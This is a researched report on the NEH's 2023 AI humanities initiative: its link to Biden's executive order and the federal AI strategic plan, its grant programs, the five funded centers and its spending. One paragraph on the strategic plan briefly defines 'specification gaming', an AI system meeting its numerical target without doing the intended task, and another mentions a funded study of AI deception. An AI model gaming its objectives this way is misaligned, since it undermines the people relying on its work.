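# The National Endowment for the Humanities' "Humanities Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence" initiative

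## What the NEH announced in October 2023

On October 30, 2023, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US federal agency that funds work in history, philosophy, literature and related fields, announced "Humanities Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence", an initiative to support research into the ethical, legal and societal implications of artificial intelligence (AI). In its press release, the NEH (2023) called the initiative "agency-wide" and presented it as a response to President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same day.

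Congress created the NEH in 1965, alongside a sister agency for the arts. NEH's *The National Endowment for the Humanities*, an administrative history of the agency's first years, traces the law to a private commission made up mainly of university presidents and professors. In 1964 the commission called for a humanities counterpart to the National Science Foundation, which funds basic science, arguing that the humanities were in need and the sciences were much better financed. The agency is small by federal standards. Congress gave it $207 million in fiscal year 2023 and again in 2024, according to the NEH's table of appropriations. The 2023 appropriation was up $27 million and, according to the NEH (2023), also had to support programs run by 56 state and territorial humanities councils.

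Scholars and institutions compete for NEH grants through what the agency describes as a four-stage review. Each panel of three to six outside experts usually reads 15 to 40 applications and grades them on a scale from "Excellent" to "Not Competitive". Agency staff use the grades to draw up a list of recommendations. The National Council on the Humanities, which has 26 members nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, then votes on the list, and the chair makes the final decision. The earlier stages are advisory, but the law normally requires the chair to wait for the Council's view. The NEH says it receives about 5,700 applications a year and funds about 900, or roughly 16 percent.

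Lowe knew this process from serving on the National Council from 2015 to 2022 (NEH, *Shelly C. Lowe (Navajo)*). She is a citizen of the Navajo Nation, grew up on its reservation in Arizona, and spent her career in university administration, including posts at Yale and as head of Harvard's Native American program. When Biden nominated her, the NEH (2021) noted that she was the first Native American and the second woman a president had selected to lead the agency. The Senate confirmed her on February 2, 2022 (NEH, *Statement from Shelly C. Lowe on Her Confirmation*, 2022).

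The initiative was a label and a set of priorities, with no application of its own. The NEH directed interested scholars to eight grant programs, each with its own rules, deadlines and budget. One of these, Humanities Research Centers on Artificial Intelligence (the AI centers program), was new. Others, such as Fellowships and Summer Stipends, would presumably have accepted a good proposal on AI the year before.

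It is less clear how much weight the "area of special interest" label carries in grading. On October 24, six days before the announcement, the NEH published the first funding notice for its new program, *Humanities Research Centers on Artificial Intelligence*. The notice listed three other initiatives as areas of special interest: one on democracy, equity and climate change; one on hate-motivated violence; and one, run with the Department of the Interior, on the history of federal boarding schools for Native American children. It also promised all applications "equal consideration" under the program's criteria. Taken literally, this means the label encourages applications but earns them no extra credit. The AI centers program was a special case because AI was the subject of the competition, and reviewers had to judge how well a proposal fitted it.

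The press release is good evidence of what the agency wanted and what it told applicants, but it doesn't show what the agency spent or what scholars produced. Its only dollar figure is a maximum of $750,000 for a research center. The release gives no overall budget, planned number of awards or measure of success.

### The stated aims

The initiative's general aim was to "understand and address" the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI, a phrase that the White House's 2023 strategic plan for AI research also uses. Ethical questions concern what people ought to do with a technology and who answers for the harm it causes. Legal questions concern rights and duties, and societal questions concern the effects on work, schools, courts and other institutions. A single project usually touches all of these. NEH's *Announcing New ODH Awards (April 2024)* (2024) lists 19 grants that the agency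 made half a year later, including one for a study by Julia Ticona and Caitlin Petre of how people in the creative industries deal with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music). Asking what a writer's work is worth once a machine can imitate it raises questions about contracts and about why people value human authorship at all.

The agency named three areas of particular interest within this general aim but did not define them. The same list of grants includes a plausible example of each, though the NEH did not sort the projects by area and the matches here are based on subject.

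The announcement listed "Truth, trust, and democracy" first. Peter Asaro of the New School received support for a book on how AI systems can deceive and manipulate people. Experiments can measure how many readers believe a fabricated article, but whether a machine with no intentions can lie is a philosophical question, as is whether manipulation wrongs someone even when the message is true. Philosophers have long studied deception, and a democracy needs some answer to both questions before it can write rules against AI-made propaganda.

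"Safety and security" is the area most likely to mislead a reader who knows the words from AI research. Kathleen Vogel's project at Arizona State University, a book on the social implications of AI in the US national security community, shows what a humanities scholar might study under this heading. A scholar could ask how intelligence analysts' judgment changes when software reads the material first, and who is responsible when the resulting assessment is wrong.

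Among AI researchers, "safety" more often means the technical work of making a system behave as intended. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* puts that work under a separate strategy from ethical, legal and societal issues. The safety strategy covers testing methods that scale to larger systems, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program stays within set limits), and defenses against attackers who tamper with a model's data. It also lists long-term dangers, including "specification gaming", in which a system learns to meet its numerical target without doing the task the target was meant to measure.

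The NEH could not have paid for much of this. Its funding notice of October 2023 excluded projects outside the humanities, and slides that the NEH (2024) showed to applicants the following February list "science research" and "quantitative social sciences" among the things it does not support, along with advocacy and policy work. A philosopher examining the argument that advanced AI threatens human survival would probably have been eligible, but an engineer with a method for making a model safer would not. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the agency had such engineering work in mind.

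The third area was "privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties". Vanessa Massaro, Darakhshan Mir and Nathan Ryan at Bucknell University received a grant to study how algorithmic decision tools affect the lives of people in and around Pennsylvania's prison system, partly through their stories. The National Science and Technology Council notes that some well-known mathematical definitions of bias lead to conflicting recommendations, so a tool that is fair by one definition may be unfair by another. A programmer can build the tool to satisfy either definition, but deciding which kind of equal treatment the state owes a prisoner is humanistic work that requires moral and legal argument rather than more data.

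### The agency's case for its own role

That last example is about the best support one can find for the NEH's main argument, which was that questions about the implications of AI are "fundamentally rooted in the humanities". The agency counted ethics, law, history and philosophy among the humanities, as well as anthropology, sociology, media studies and cultural studies. To some extent this is true by definition. The current statute, which the agency reproduced in its funding notice, names history, jurisprudence, philosophy and ethics, and admits those parts of the social sciences that use humanistic methods. (Ethics was not in the 1965 list; Congress added it later.)

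The argument is too broad as a description of the whole field. Under the heading of ethical, legal and societal implications, the National Science and Technology Council asked for encryption techniques that protect personal data, metrics of fairness and accountability, and social science on how AI changes organizations. Humanities scholars can say what such metrics ought to capture, but somebody else has to build them. Lowe's statement has a similar problem. She said that the humanities provide "the ethical compass and historical context" for understanding AI, and that both the creators and the users of AI would get tools from them. But moral philosophers disagree about most of the questions above, so they can't offer the single direction that "compass" implies. They can offer a clearer view of what each answer commits one to, which is still worth having. The announcement also leaves open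 how any of this would reach the creators of AI, since the grants were for scholars and their institutions.

The NEH also made a legal argument, writing that its founding legislation "tasks the agency with making the American people" into "masters of their technology and not its unthinking servants". It repeated the sentence on the initiative's web page, NEH's *Humanities Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, and in its 2024 funding notice. In the law, the phrase about technology appears in the opening findings, where Congress explained why it was acting, rather than as a task for the agency. The NEH's own history quotes the 1965 text as saying that democracy must encourage education that will leave "men masters of their technology and not its unthinking servant".

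The version in the press release, with its plural "servants", comes from a 1990 revision. The *National Foundation on the Arts and the Humanities Act of 1965*, as amended that year, mentions education and "access to the arts and the humanities" for people of all backgrounds. Both versions of the sentence place the duty on democracy and mention no agency. Section 7(c) of the 1965 act separately authorized the NEH's chair to support research, award fellowships, promote public understanding of the humanities, and do a few similar things.

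The initiative is still lawful, since it falls well within the NEH's power to support research. The concern about citizens serving their machines applies to AI as well as it did to any technology in 1965. But the finding that expresses this concern is about education, while the NEH was announcing a research initiative.

When the first AI centers received their grants in August 2024, Veljko Dubljevic, a philosopher at North Carolina State University, said in Techstrong AI's *NEH Awards College Grants for Research Into Cultural Implications of AI* (2024) that most money for AI had gone to basic science or development, and little had supported ethical and philosophical reflection. This repeated the complaint of 1964. Dubljevic had just won one of the grants, so he was hardly neutral, but he knew the funding firsthand because he had relied mainly on the National Science Foundation for his own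 research.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets and limited government, told Techstrong AI that too many academic centers look only at the hypothetical downsides of AI, and that he hoped these would be balanced. The agency's wording lends his concern some support. In its press release, the agency sought projects on the "impacts" of AI on truth, safety and privacy, and Lowe spoke of "risks and rewards". But the same sentence in the funding notice, which applicants had to satisfy, has "risks" in place of "impacts". That wording leans toward the downsides, though it does not show what any scholar went on to conclude.

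In slides for a December 2023 talk, Brett Bobley (2023) of the NEH's Office of Digital Humanities gave as a "key takeaway" that the agency was keen to show that the world needs humanities researchers to face global challenges, including AI. So the initiative was partly an argument for the humanities, prompted by AI. This is no reason to dismiss the argument, but it helps explain why the agency made it so broadly.

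### Where history and AI literacy come in

History has a modest place in the announcement. The agency named it as one of the disciplines in which questions about AI are rooted, and Lowe mentioned "historical context", but none of the three areas of interest is historical. Another of the April 2024 grants illustrates what such context might be. It went to Anna Mae Duane and Stephen Dyson at the University of Connecticut, who planned a podcast series and book chapters on how old narratives of slavery and servitude have shaped the popular understanding of AI. People who picture an AI system as a servant who may one day revolt are using an image much older than the technology, and a historian can show where it came from.

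The announcement does not use the term "AI literacy", which means the ability of non-specialists to understand, use and judge AI systems. Lowe's remark about giving tools to users expresses a similar idea. The closest funding opportunity is a program offering scholars, humanities professionals and advanced graduate students professional training in the latest research on "humanistic AI".

The funding notice of October 24 listed "training courses for AI literacy in the humanities" as one example of what a new research center might produce. Applicants needed at least two such outcomes to be competitive, but they could choose others, such as a lecture series or a book, so AI literacy training was optional. The notice also ruled out projects whose main focus was teaching or curriculum development.

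AI literacy became more prominent in the initiative over the following year. In August 2024 the NEH (2024) listed "training and curriculum projects that increase AI literacy among humanities scholars and the public" among the work it had funded since launching the initiative. The next funding notice for the AI centers program, NEH's *Humanities Research Centers on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued on September 4, encouraged centers to include educational and public programming that would raise AI literacy from kindergarten through university. AI literacy can therefore be described as one of the initiative's aims in 2024, but this emphasis came after the October 2023 announcement.

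## What the dated documents show about the executive order

The NEH announced its initiative on October 30, 2023, the day President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and described it as "in response to" the order. This could mean that the order led the agency to create the initiative, or only that the agency used the order as the occasion to announce it. The second reading fits the earlier documents better, because the NEH had scheduled the AI centers program by August 2 and its staff were using the initiative's name by mid-August.

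### What the order did

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is 39 pages long. In it, Biden set out eight principles on subjects including safety and security, workers, civil rights and privacy. He then gave tasks to named officials, most with a deadline counted in days.

Some of the order's most demanding provisions, in force until its revocation in January 2025, applied to companies building the largest AI systems. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require these companies to report their training plans, security measures and the results of tests in which experts try to make a system misbehave. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Other provisions called for guidelines on safe development, screening of orders for synthetic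 DNA, methods for labeling AI-made images and text, easier visas for AI specialists, and a chief AI officer in each agency.

Biden did not name the NEH or mention the humanities in the order. He did give other agencies specific tasks to support AI research. He told the director of the National Science Foundation to start a pilot of a shared national computing resource for AI researchers within 90 days, and to establish at least four new AI research institutes within 540 days, beyond the 25 already running. He gave the Secretary of Energy a goal of training 500 new researchers by 2025. He also created a White House council on AI with a chair and 28 other named officials. The head of the NEH was not one of them, although the chair could invite other agencies.

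Some of the order's duties applied to agencies in general, and so presumably to the NEH. The order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulatory agencies, but the NEH is not a regulator. Agencies had to follow the eight principles when carrying out the order, train their staff in AI, and prevent discrimination where federal programs and benefits relied on AI. These duties concern an agency's own use of AI, and the NEH could have met all of them without funding any studies of AI.

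The order comes closest to an invitation in its opening section, where Biden called for a "society-wide effort" that would include academia. An agency that funds academic research could reasonably take this as encouragement, but not as an instruction.

### The plan that the NEH cited

In the program description of its October funding notice, the NEH wrote that the AI centers program "addresses Strategy #3" of the 2023 strategic plan, and it required centers to study the implications of AI "as outlined by" that plan. The description did not mention an executive order. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, had released the plan on May 23, five months before the order.

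The plan sets out nine strategies for federal AI research, and the third is to "Understand and Address the Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications of AI". The National Science and Technology Council divided it into four lines of work:

- Designers should build values such as privacy and accountability into a system from the start, since design choices often trade one value against another.
- Researchers should look for workable ways to govern AI. One suggestion was a review board that would steer scientists away from research likely to cause harm without clear benefit.
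- AI should itself help with social problems such as unequal health care, though the council warned against applying technology where it doesn't fit.
- Researchers should study the wider effects of AI on work, medicine, education and public information.

The NEH took its justification from the last of these. Its notice quoted the council's statement that research was needed to "understand, anticipate, and mitigate harm" and to learn how the benefits of AI were likely to be distributed. In the next sentence, which the NEH did not quote, the council asked for large-scale research on feedback between AI and society, using systems engineering and complexity theory. Few humanities centers could do that. But in a passage on research partnerships, the plan also listed ethics, linguistics and philosophy among the disciplines that AI research must bring together, which gave the humanities a small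 opening that the order did not.

The NEH also borrowed wording from the plan. The initiative's stated aim repeats the title of Strategy 3 almost word for word, including the phrase "ethical, legal, and societal implications," which does not occur in the order. The plan's executive summary opens with a sentence calling AI "one of the most powerful technologies of our time," and the same sentence appears in the NEH's funding notice and announcement.

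The shared phrase can't show when the NEH began planning, because Strategy 3 was one of eight strategies the council carried over from its 2019 plan. The citation is better evidence, since the NEH named the 2023 edition and quoted from it.

### From August to October 2023

On August 2, 2023, the NEH posted a forecast of the AI centers program on Grants.gov, the federal grants website. Agencies use forecasts to announce competitions before the full rules are ready. This one gave the program's title, purpose, and budget, and an application deadline of February 14, 2024, which the agency later kept. It required centers to work on "the ethical, legal, or societal implications" of AI. The NEH expected to publish the full notice on November 2. The forecast did not name the wider initiative, but it shows that the initiative's largest new part was in preparation 89 days before the order. The record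 is still in its first version, last updated the day it was posted, so these details were not added later.

The initiative's name appears soon afterward in *Grant program announcement*, a message Sheila Brennan sent to a mailing list for internet researchers. Brennan was advertising Dangers and Opportunities, an NEH program for research on technology and society that she helped to run. She added that the NEH "is also launching a new initiative, Humanities Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence", and described its aim in nearly the same words that the agency used in October. The message has no date, but Brennan invited readers to a question session on August 15, 2023, so she must have sent it by then, more than ten weeks before the order. It is the most important evidence on this question because it shows that the initiative as a whole, and not just one of its programs, was already planned.

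The agency had also begun to use an existing program for the same purpose. A New Jersey Institute of Technology summary of the agency's Dangers and Opportunities program lists a "special encouragement" for research on the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI as new for 2023–24. The summary is undated, but the encouragement was of little use unless applicants saw it before that year's deadline, October 11. If they did, scholars were applying with AI projects almost three weeks before Biden signed the order.

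The NEH published the full notice for the AI centers program on October 24, nine days earlier than forecast. The agency wrote in the notice that it "will launch" the initiative in fall 2023. Biden signed the order on October 30, six days after the notice came out, and the NEH announced the initiative in a press release dated the same day.

### Whether the October notice is the original text

The surviving text of the notice may not predate the order. The document is marked as published on October 24, but agencies can replace a file without changing that date. The notice's Grants.gov record is in its fifth version, and the NEH last updated it on November 2, three days after the order. The record does not include a reason for the updates, which may have changed the text or only corrected something as trivial as a link.

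Two universities' calls to their own faculty give only limited evidence of what the notice said before its last update. Vanderbilt University's *Limited Submission Opportunity* repeats the three areas of interest as they stand in the surviving notice, including the word "risks", along with the list of possible outcomes and the award terms. It does not mention the initiative, the strategic plan or Strategy 3. The call is undated apart from a November 29 deadline for Vanderbilt's internal contest, so the university may have worked from the revised notice. Boston University's *Limited Submission Opportunity* (2023) dates from November 1, one day before the last update. It describes the notice's interest in civil rights, privacy and equity, so those themes were not new in that update.

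Brennan's message confirms the initiative's name independently of the notice. The paragraph containing "will launch" is probably original, since the future tense would be odd in text written after October 30. The notice's summary, however, describes the program as "launched through" the initiative, which could be a later edit or loose drafting. The reference to Strategy 3 comes directly after the "will launch" paragraph and is probably just as old, but no outside source verifies this.

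One theme, equity, could conceivably have come from the order. The surviving notice states a particular interest in it, and "equity and civil rights" is one of the order's eight principles. The NEH might have added the theme in the two days between the order and Boston University's call. But it did not need the order to do so, because promoting equity was already part of Strategy 3 in May.

Even if the NEH revised the notice after October 30, the revision would not support the claim that the order was the source of the program, because the NEH could have cited the order in the program description and did not.

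### Weighing the explanations

The evidence that the order caused the initiative is mainly the NEH's own statements. The NEH wrote in its press release that the initiative was "in response to" the order, and it kept "responds to" on its web page. In both places it said only that its investment "aligns with" the strategic plan. The funding notice suggests the reverse, since it gives the plan as its basis and does not mention the order. The NEH was in a position to know its own reasons, so its statements deserve some weight. But an order signed in October cannot have prompted a program that the NEH forecast in August, or an initiative that Brennan named that same August.

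Part of the claim could still be true in two ways. NEH staff may have known during the summer that an order was coming and planned for it, though neither the forecast nor Brennan's message refers to one. Alternatively, the order may have made the initiative bigger. The August documents connect AI with two grant programs, and the October announcement lists eight. The agency could have expanded the list because it expected an order, but listing programs that already accepted proposals on AI would have taken very little effort, and it might have done so anyway.

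The evidence is much stronger that the NEH planned the initiative first and timed the launch to the order. The agency had promised a fall launch without giving a date, then chose the day of the signing. This can't be a coincidence, because the press release describes the order's contents. Either the NEH knew of the order in advance or someone added a paragraph to a finished release that day.

The agency had also tied an earlier initiative to a White House event. In the same funding notice, the NEH wrote that it had launched its initiative against hate-motivated violence "in coordination with" a White House summit in September 2022. Announcing the AI initiative alongside the order would follow that precedent. It would also have given a small agency some of the attention the order received, although no document from 2023 gives this as the reason.

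The remaining explanation is that the order and the initiative both came out of an existing White House agenda. This is compatible with a timed launch, and it explains the initiative's content better than the order does. The White House asked for public comments on its AI research plan in February 2022 and received more than 60 responses. According to the National Science and Technology Council, most dealt with the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI or with its safety and security. When the finished plan came out in May 2023, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Takes New Steps to Advance Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research* (2023) described an "ongoing effort" toward a comprehensive strategy on AI risks and opportunities.

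The White House also used the May announcement to present a Department of Education report on AI in teaching. In October, Biden's order told the Secretary of Education to develop a toolkit based on that report's recommendations. The NEH similarly used Strategy 3 of the strategic plan, released in May, for a program it launched in the fall, but there is no record of anyone in the White House asking it to. The order does not cite the plan, and the plan's writing team came from agencies such as the National Science Foundation, NASA and the National Institutes of Health, with no one from the NEH. The NEH appears to have found a place for itself in the administration's plans before the order was issued.

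## Which grant programs carried the initiative and what they funded

When the NEH launched the initiative, it told scholars which of the eight grant programs suited which kind of applicant. Its web page on the initiative also briefly described each program. The agency had created only the AI centers program specifically for the initiative.

| Grant program | Who it was for | What it could pay for |
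|---|---|---|
| Humanities Research Centers on Artificial Intelligence | Universities and independent research organizations | A new research center, up to $750,000 |
| Dangers and Opportunities of Technology | Scholars or teams based at an institution | Research on technology and society, up to $75,000 for one person or $150,000 for a team |
| Collaborative Research | Teams of scholars | Planning an international AI project, or a scholarly meeting on AI |
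| Institutes for Advanced Topics in the Digital Humanities | Institutions that train others | Courses for scholars, humanities professionals and advanced graduate students |
| Fellowships | Individual scholars | Research and writing, generally up to $60,000 |
| Awards for Faculty | Faculty at historically Black, Hispanic-serving and tribal colleges | Research and writing |
| Summer Stipends | Individual scholars | Two months of full-time work, at $6,000 in 2024 |
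| Public Scholars | Individual authors | Books for general readers |

The Dangers and Opportunities program was also new, but it predated the initiative. The NEH announced the program's first awards in August 2023, according to NEH's *Announcing New ODH Awards (August 2023)* (2023), and was already taking applications for the next deadline, October 11. A grant from the program does not necessarily fund work on AI. NEH's *August 2023 Awards for Dangers and Opportunities of Technology* (2023) includes a study of how TikTok creators explain the platform's algorithms to themselves, and another on the ethics of using biotechnology in conservation. Brennan told applicants they could study technology from any period. The program was also part of another NEH initiative, American Tapestry, according to NJIT's summary.

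The NEH could also fund AI projects outside the initiative. *The 2024 Critical AI Funding Landscape* (Leonard, 2024), a survey for a humanities and machine learning center at the University of California, Santa Barbara, lists a Collaborative Research grant of $24,970 to Lauren Goodlad of Rutgers University. The grant began in October 2021 and paid for international collaboration on humanities perspectives on AI, which closely resembled what the NEH invited teams to propose two years later.

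### How the AI centers program worked

Applicants to the AI centers program had to propose a new center. In its first funding notice, the NEH defined a center as "a sustained collaboration among scholars" on a specific topic and did not require a physical location. Scholars in the humanities or humanistic social sciences had to lead the center, but the agency also wanted members from other disciplines. Universities, nonprofit organizations, and state, local and tribal governments could each submit one application. Individuals, companies and foreign organizations were not eligible.

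A center could request up to $500,000 in outright funds over three years. The NEH capped this at $200,000 a year, so a center that wanted the full amount had to extend the work into a third year. A center could also request $250,000 in matching funds, which the NEH would release only as the center raised an equal amount from third parties. Federal money, the university's own money and donated services did not count toward the match. The center had to secure its gifts at least a year before the grant ended, or the NEH could reduce or terminate the award. A center that received the full outright amount and raised the whole match would have had $1 million to spend, including $250,000 from donors.

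In return, the center had to carry out at least two activities on the ethical, legal or societal implications of AI, such as joint research, a lecture series or mentoring younger scholars. By the end of the first year, it also needed a leadership structure, a mission statement and an institutional plan for continuing after the grant ended. The application had to include a letter from a president, provost, dean or similar leader supporting the center's formal designation.

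Reviewers judged the importance of the topic, the proposed activities, the people, the work plan, and the plans for sharing results and continuing the work after the grant. They also had to estimate how likely the university was to formally establish the center and sustain it. This mattered because the grant could fund several years of scholarly work, but the university would have to pay for much of the center's operation. The NEH did not cover construction, renovation, or administrative staff who supported a center's general operations, and it rejected projects that spent more than a third of their direct costs on equipment and supplies.

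The NEH expected to make about two awards worth $1 million in total, but it made five, worth $2.72 million. Congress had not raised the agency's budget for 2024, so the extra money was probably diverted from other uses. The NEH did not explain the increase, but strong applications may be part of the reason. A member of the winning team at North Carolina State University told Techstrong AI that the competition was "very, very tough", though a winner is likely to say so, and the NEH did not give the number of applicants when it announced the awards.

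### The five centers

NEH (2024) announced the winners on August 27, 2024. The start dates in this table come from Leonard.

| Center | Directors | NEH funds | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Artificial Intelligence and Experimental Futures, University of California, Davis | Colin Milburn | $499,717 | October 2024 |
| Wihanble S'a Center, Bard College | Suzanne Kite | $500,000 | January 2025 |
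| Embedding AI in Society Ethically Center, North Carolina State University | Veljko Dubljevic | $500,000 | July 2025 |
| Center for Creativity and Authenticity in AI Cultural Production, University of Oklahoma | Hunter Heyck, Kim Marshall and Pete Froslie | $498,129 | July 2025 |
| Center for Liberal Arts and AI, University of Richmond | Lauren Tilton | $491,863, plus $226,602 in matching funds | August 2025 |

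The outright funds total $2,489,709. The better-known figure of $2.72 million includes Richmond's matching funds, which the university could collect only by raising the same amount from donors. No other center was offered matching funds. According to Leonard, UC Davis promised its own money, but the NEH could not have matched it under its rules.

The Davis center's subject was the "democratization" of AI, roughly how the public could have more say in developing and governing AI. Milburn, who has written about video games and science fiction, planned six collaborative projects, three public workshops, a conference and an online handbook of best practices on civil rights and AI. The center also wanted to try out new AI systems and have communities help design them.

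Two of the centers took up questions about Indigenous peoples. Kite, an Oglala Lakota artist who uses machine learning in her work, proposed to develop Indigenous protocols for building AI. Her team would write articles and a book, hold symposia, and use the protocols to guide the design of wearable and other digital devices. At Oklahoma, one theme was Native American cultural sovereignty, which presumably includes who may decide whether a machine imitates a people's art or stories. Oklahoma's broader subject was what creativity, authenticity and appropriation mean when a system can generate images and text. Six research teams were to study this and public trust, and to publish edited volumes from their conferences.

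North Carolina State's plan was closest to the usual work of an ethics center. Dubljevic's team would study "agent-based AI", meaning systems that act with some independence, and edit special journal issues on self-driving vehicles, large language models and technology for the care of older people. The team also planned an annual conference, mentoring for postdoctoral researchers and a graduate minor in AI ethics. The project's co-directors came from communication, English, computer science and law.

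Richmond's center, which specialized in visual AI, was to serve a consortium of 16 liberal arts colleges across the Southeast, most of which would presumably struggle to support such a center alone. It planned to fund research fellows, help faculty add courses on AI ethics, and hold a symposium on access, power and the environmental effects of AI.

None of the five made "safety and security" its main subject, although the agency had named it as one of its three areas of interest. The plans only partly support Adam Thierer's worry that academic centers dwell on the downsides of AI, because the Davis and Bard teams meant to influence how people build the technology.

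The rule against existing centers probably shut out groups with a record in the field, such as the Critical AI initiative that Rutgers had launched in 2021, and it favored universities that were just starting. Leonard found that none of Oklahoma's three directors had published scholarly work on AI and wrote the same of Richmond's Tilton, while noting Tilton's articles in digital humanities journals. The NEH, however, credited Richmond with "an existing strength in visual AI". Both descriptions could be fair if Richmond's strength was in using AI to study images rather than in studying AI itself. The rule makes sense as a way to bring more humanities scholars into the subject, but less sense as a way to get good research quickly.

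The Mellon Foundation, a private funder of the arts and humanities, also paid for work on AI. In 2023 it gave $1.3 million to a network of Atlanta universities and $1.2 million to Lake Forest College, each more than twice the size of a typical NEH center grant. But Leonard found that only the NEH had openly invited proposals for new centers of this kind, so a college without a connection to a private foundation had at least one place to apply.

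### Smaller grants

The largest group of smaller awards came in April 2024, when NEH (2024) announced 19 Dangers and Opportunities grants worth $1.9 million. The agency had expected to award 12 grants worth $1.0 million, according to HigherGov's copy of the official listing, *Dangers and Opportunities of Technology* (2023).

Only seven of the 19 project descriptions in the NEH list refer to AI by name or to a product such as ChatGPT. Four of them describe the projects on intelligence analysts, deception, slavery narratives and creative workers. In two others, Charlotte Kent of Montclair State University interviews artists about agency in art made with generative AI, and a team in Los Angeles and Hawai'i studies how new teachers think about ChatGPT in culturally diverse classrooms. Edward Kang and Juana Becerra Sandoval lead the seventh project, on "machine listening", or software that analyzes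 sound.

The seven grants total $806,854, about 42 percent of the $1.9 million, based on the sums in NEH's *Grant Awards and Offers, April 2024* (2024) and in Leonard's survey. The Bucknell study of algorithms in Pennsylvania's prison system arguably belongs with them. Including it would raise the share to at most about half, since the maximum grant was $150,000. Much of the remaining money went to projects that have little to do with AI, including a history of life-support machines and their effect on how Americans die, a history of a rail line in the Washington suburbs, and a study of pesticides and agricultural biotechnology.

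At least two Summer Stipends in April 2024 funded AI projects. Lindsay Brainard of the University of Alabama at Birmingham planned an article on why human creativity matters when machines can also produce creative work. Nell Haynes of Saint Mary's College in Indiana planned to study how AI image generators may change the meaning and value of art. The stipends were $6,000 each, so the two together cost about 2 percent as much as one center.

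The NEH also counted some projects that came from outside the eight programs:

- Eastern Connecticut State University received $25,000 to develop humanities courses on AI at five public liberal arts colleges. The money came from a program for smaller colleges, Spotlight on Humanities in Higher Education.
- The Modern Language Association, a scholarly society for language and literature, received support for a two-day meeting on how AI affects reading, writing and languages. The NEH arranged this as a cooperative agreement, a type of award in which the agency itself takes part in the work.
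- The University of Pennsylvania received $200,000 for its part in a comparison of how large corporations develop, deploy and regulate AI in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The NEH made this award through the Trans-Atlantic Platform, a partnership of 11 research funders.

In its August announcement, NEH described the first two as "under" the initiative and the Pennsylvania study as one of several "additional AI-related projects". Another of these was a weeklong institute at the University of Kansas on teaching critical AI literacy, for humanities instructors from secondary schools, community colleges and universities. It cost $216,218, about as much as 36 Summer Stipends, but each instructor could use the material in their own teaching.

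The same announcement included a grant to researchers at the University of South Dakota to develop and test SubjectSpotter, software that uses AI to assign subject tags to digitized historical materials so that people can find them more easily. This project uses AI to do humanities work, while the initiative's stated aim was to study AI's implications. Leonard left such projects out of the Santa Barbara survey for this reason. The NEH, however, included "the development of AI tools and methods" when it described its spending.

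### What the spending totals include

In August 2024 the NEH said it had awarded about $3.7 million since launching the initiative, but the awards in the announcement add up to more than that. The centers' $2.72 million and the $1.9 million for the 19 technology grants total $4.62 million, not counting the Kansas, Pennsylvania and Connecticut awards.

The agency most likely counted only the technology grants that were about AI. The centers' outright funds, the seven grants that name AI, and the Kansas, Pennsylvania and Connecticut awards add up to $3,737,781, which rounds to $3.7 million. This sum leaves out the Modern Language Association meeting, the South Dakota software and Richmond's matching funds. The close match could be a coincidence, since other combinations would also come close, and the NEH did not publish a breakdown with its figure.

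If the agency counted the centers in full, they made up nearly three-quarters of total spending. Their funding most clearly depended on the initiative, because the other programs already accepted AI projects.

The amount was small even for a small agency, about 1.8 percent of the NEH's $207 million budget for fiscal year 2024. That budget also covers the state councils and running costs, so a single round of grants is a better comparison. In August 2024, the NEH awarded $37.5 million to 240 projects, and the five centers received about 7 percent of that. AI was a noticeable new interest for the agency, and the initiative was ambitious, but its funding was small for what the NEH had called a "major" initiative in October 2023.

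The NEH later gave a figure of "over $6 million", according to an undated copy of its initiative page on the grant-search website Granted AI. The examples on that page are the five centers and the Connecticut, Kansas and Pennsylvania awards, which all date from 2024 and total about $3.16 million, or roughly half. The rest could come from later awards, a broader definition of an AI project, or both. Even the higher figure would be less than 3 percent of one year's NEH budget.

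### Early results

An award list records what the NEH agreed to support, which may differ from what it paid and from what scholars finished. NEH's *Grant Awards and Offers, August 2024* (2024) includes offers as well as awards, and an offer of matching funds may never be paid. Three of the five centers were not due to open until July or August 2025, months after the government terminated NEH grants in large numbers that April.

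Leonard's survey is the main assessment made outside the NEH before the terminations, but it is not neutral about AI. Leonard wrote it partly to advise scholars in "critical AI", who examine the technology's history, politics and social effects and are often skeptical of the industry's claims. As of December 2024, Leonard had found no output from any of the five centers, most of which had not opened. Four of the April 2024 technology grants had nothing online, and Peter Asaro's book on deception was still forthcoming. Most of these grants had been running for six months or less.

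Three of the NEH's AI grants in the survey had produced results. These are encouraging signs of what such grants can do, but they can't be attributed to the initiative, because all three grants began by October 2023 and the NEH had almost certainly chosen them before it announced the initiative. The oldest grant was Goodlad's, and its results are available through the Critical AI initiative at Rutgers. The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen of the University of Puget Sound received $147,840 for a book on AI and the limits of rationality, and had published articles in *Philosophical Studies* and *Inquiry*. Alison Langmead of the University of Pittsburgh received $66,329 to help art historians teach with image generators, and had put teaching modules and a guide online.

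Leonard complained more broadly that critical AI projects are hard to follow from outside. Many have little or no web presence, and their event pages often advertise a talk without reporting what anyone said there. Leonard warned that this makes them look like "big plans with little follow-through". A web search can also understate what scholars have done, because it will miss work they haven't posted. Kathleen Vogel had published on subjects related to the intelligence project, but Leonard could not connect the articles to the grant because none named the NEH as a funder.

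A new NEH policy would have solved only part of this problem. Bobley (2024) explained in slides from December 2024 that grantees would have to deposit their peer-reviewed journal articles in a public repository, and that this requirement would appear in funding notices from 2025. The policy did not cover scholarly books, and 12 of the 19 technology projects from April 2024 included plans for one.

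## What agency and court records show about the initiative after January 2025

President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. In another order, published at the end of that month (Federal Register, 2025), he told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his own policy of maintaining American dominance in AI to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security".

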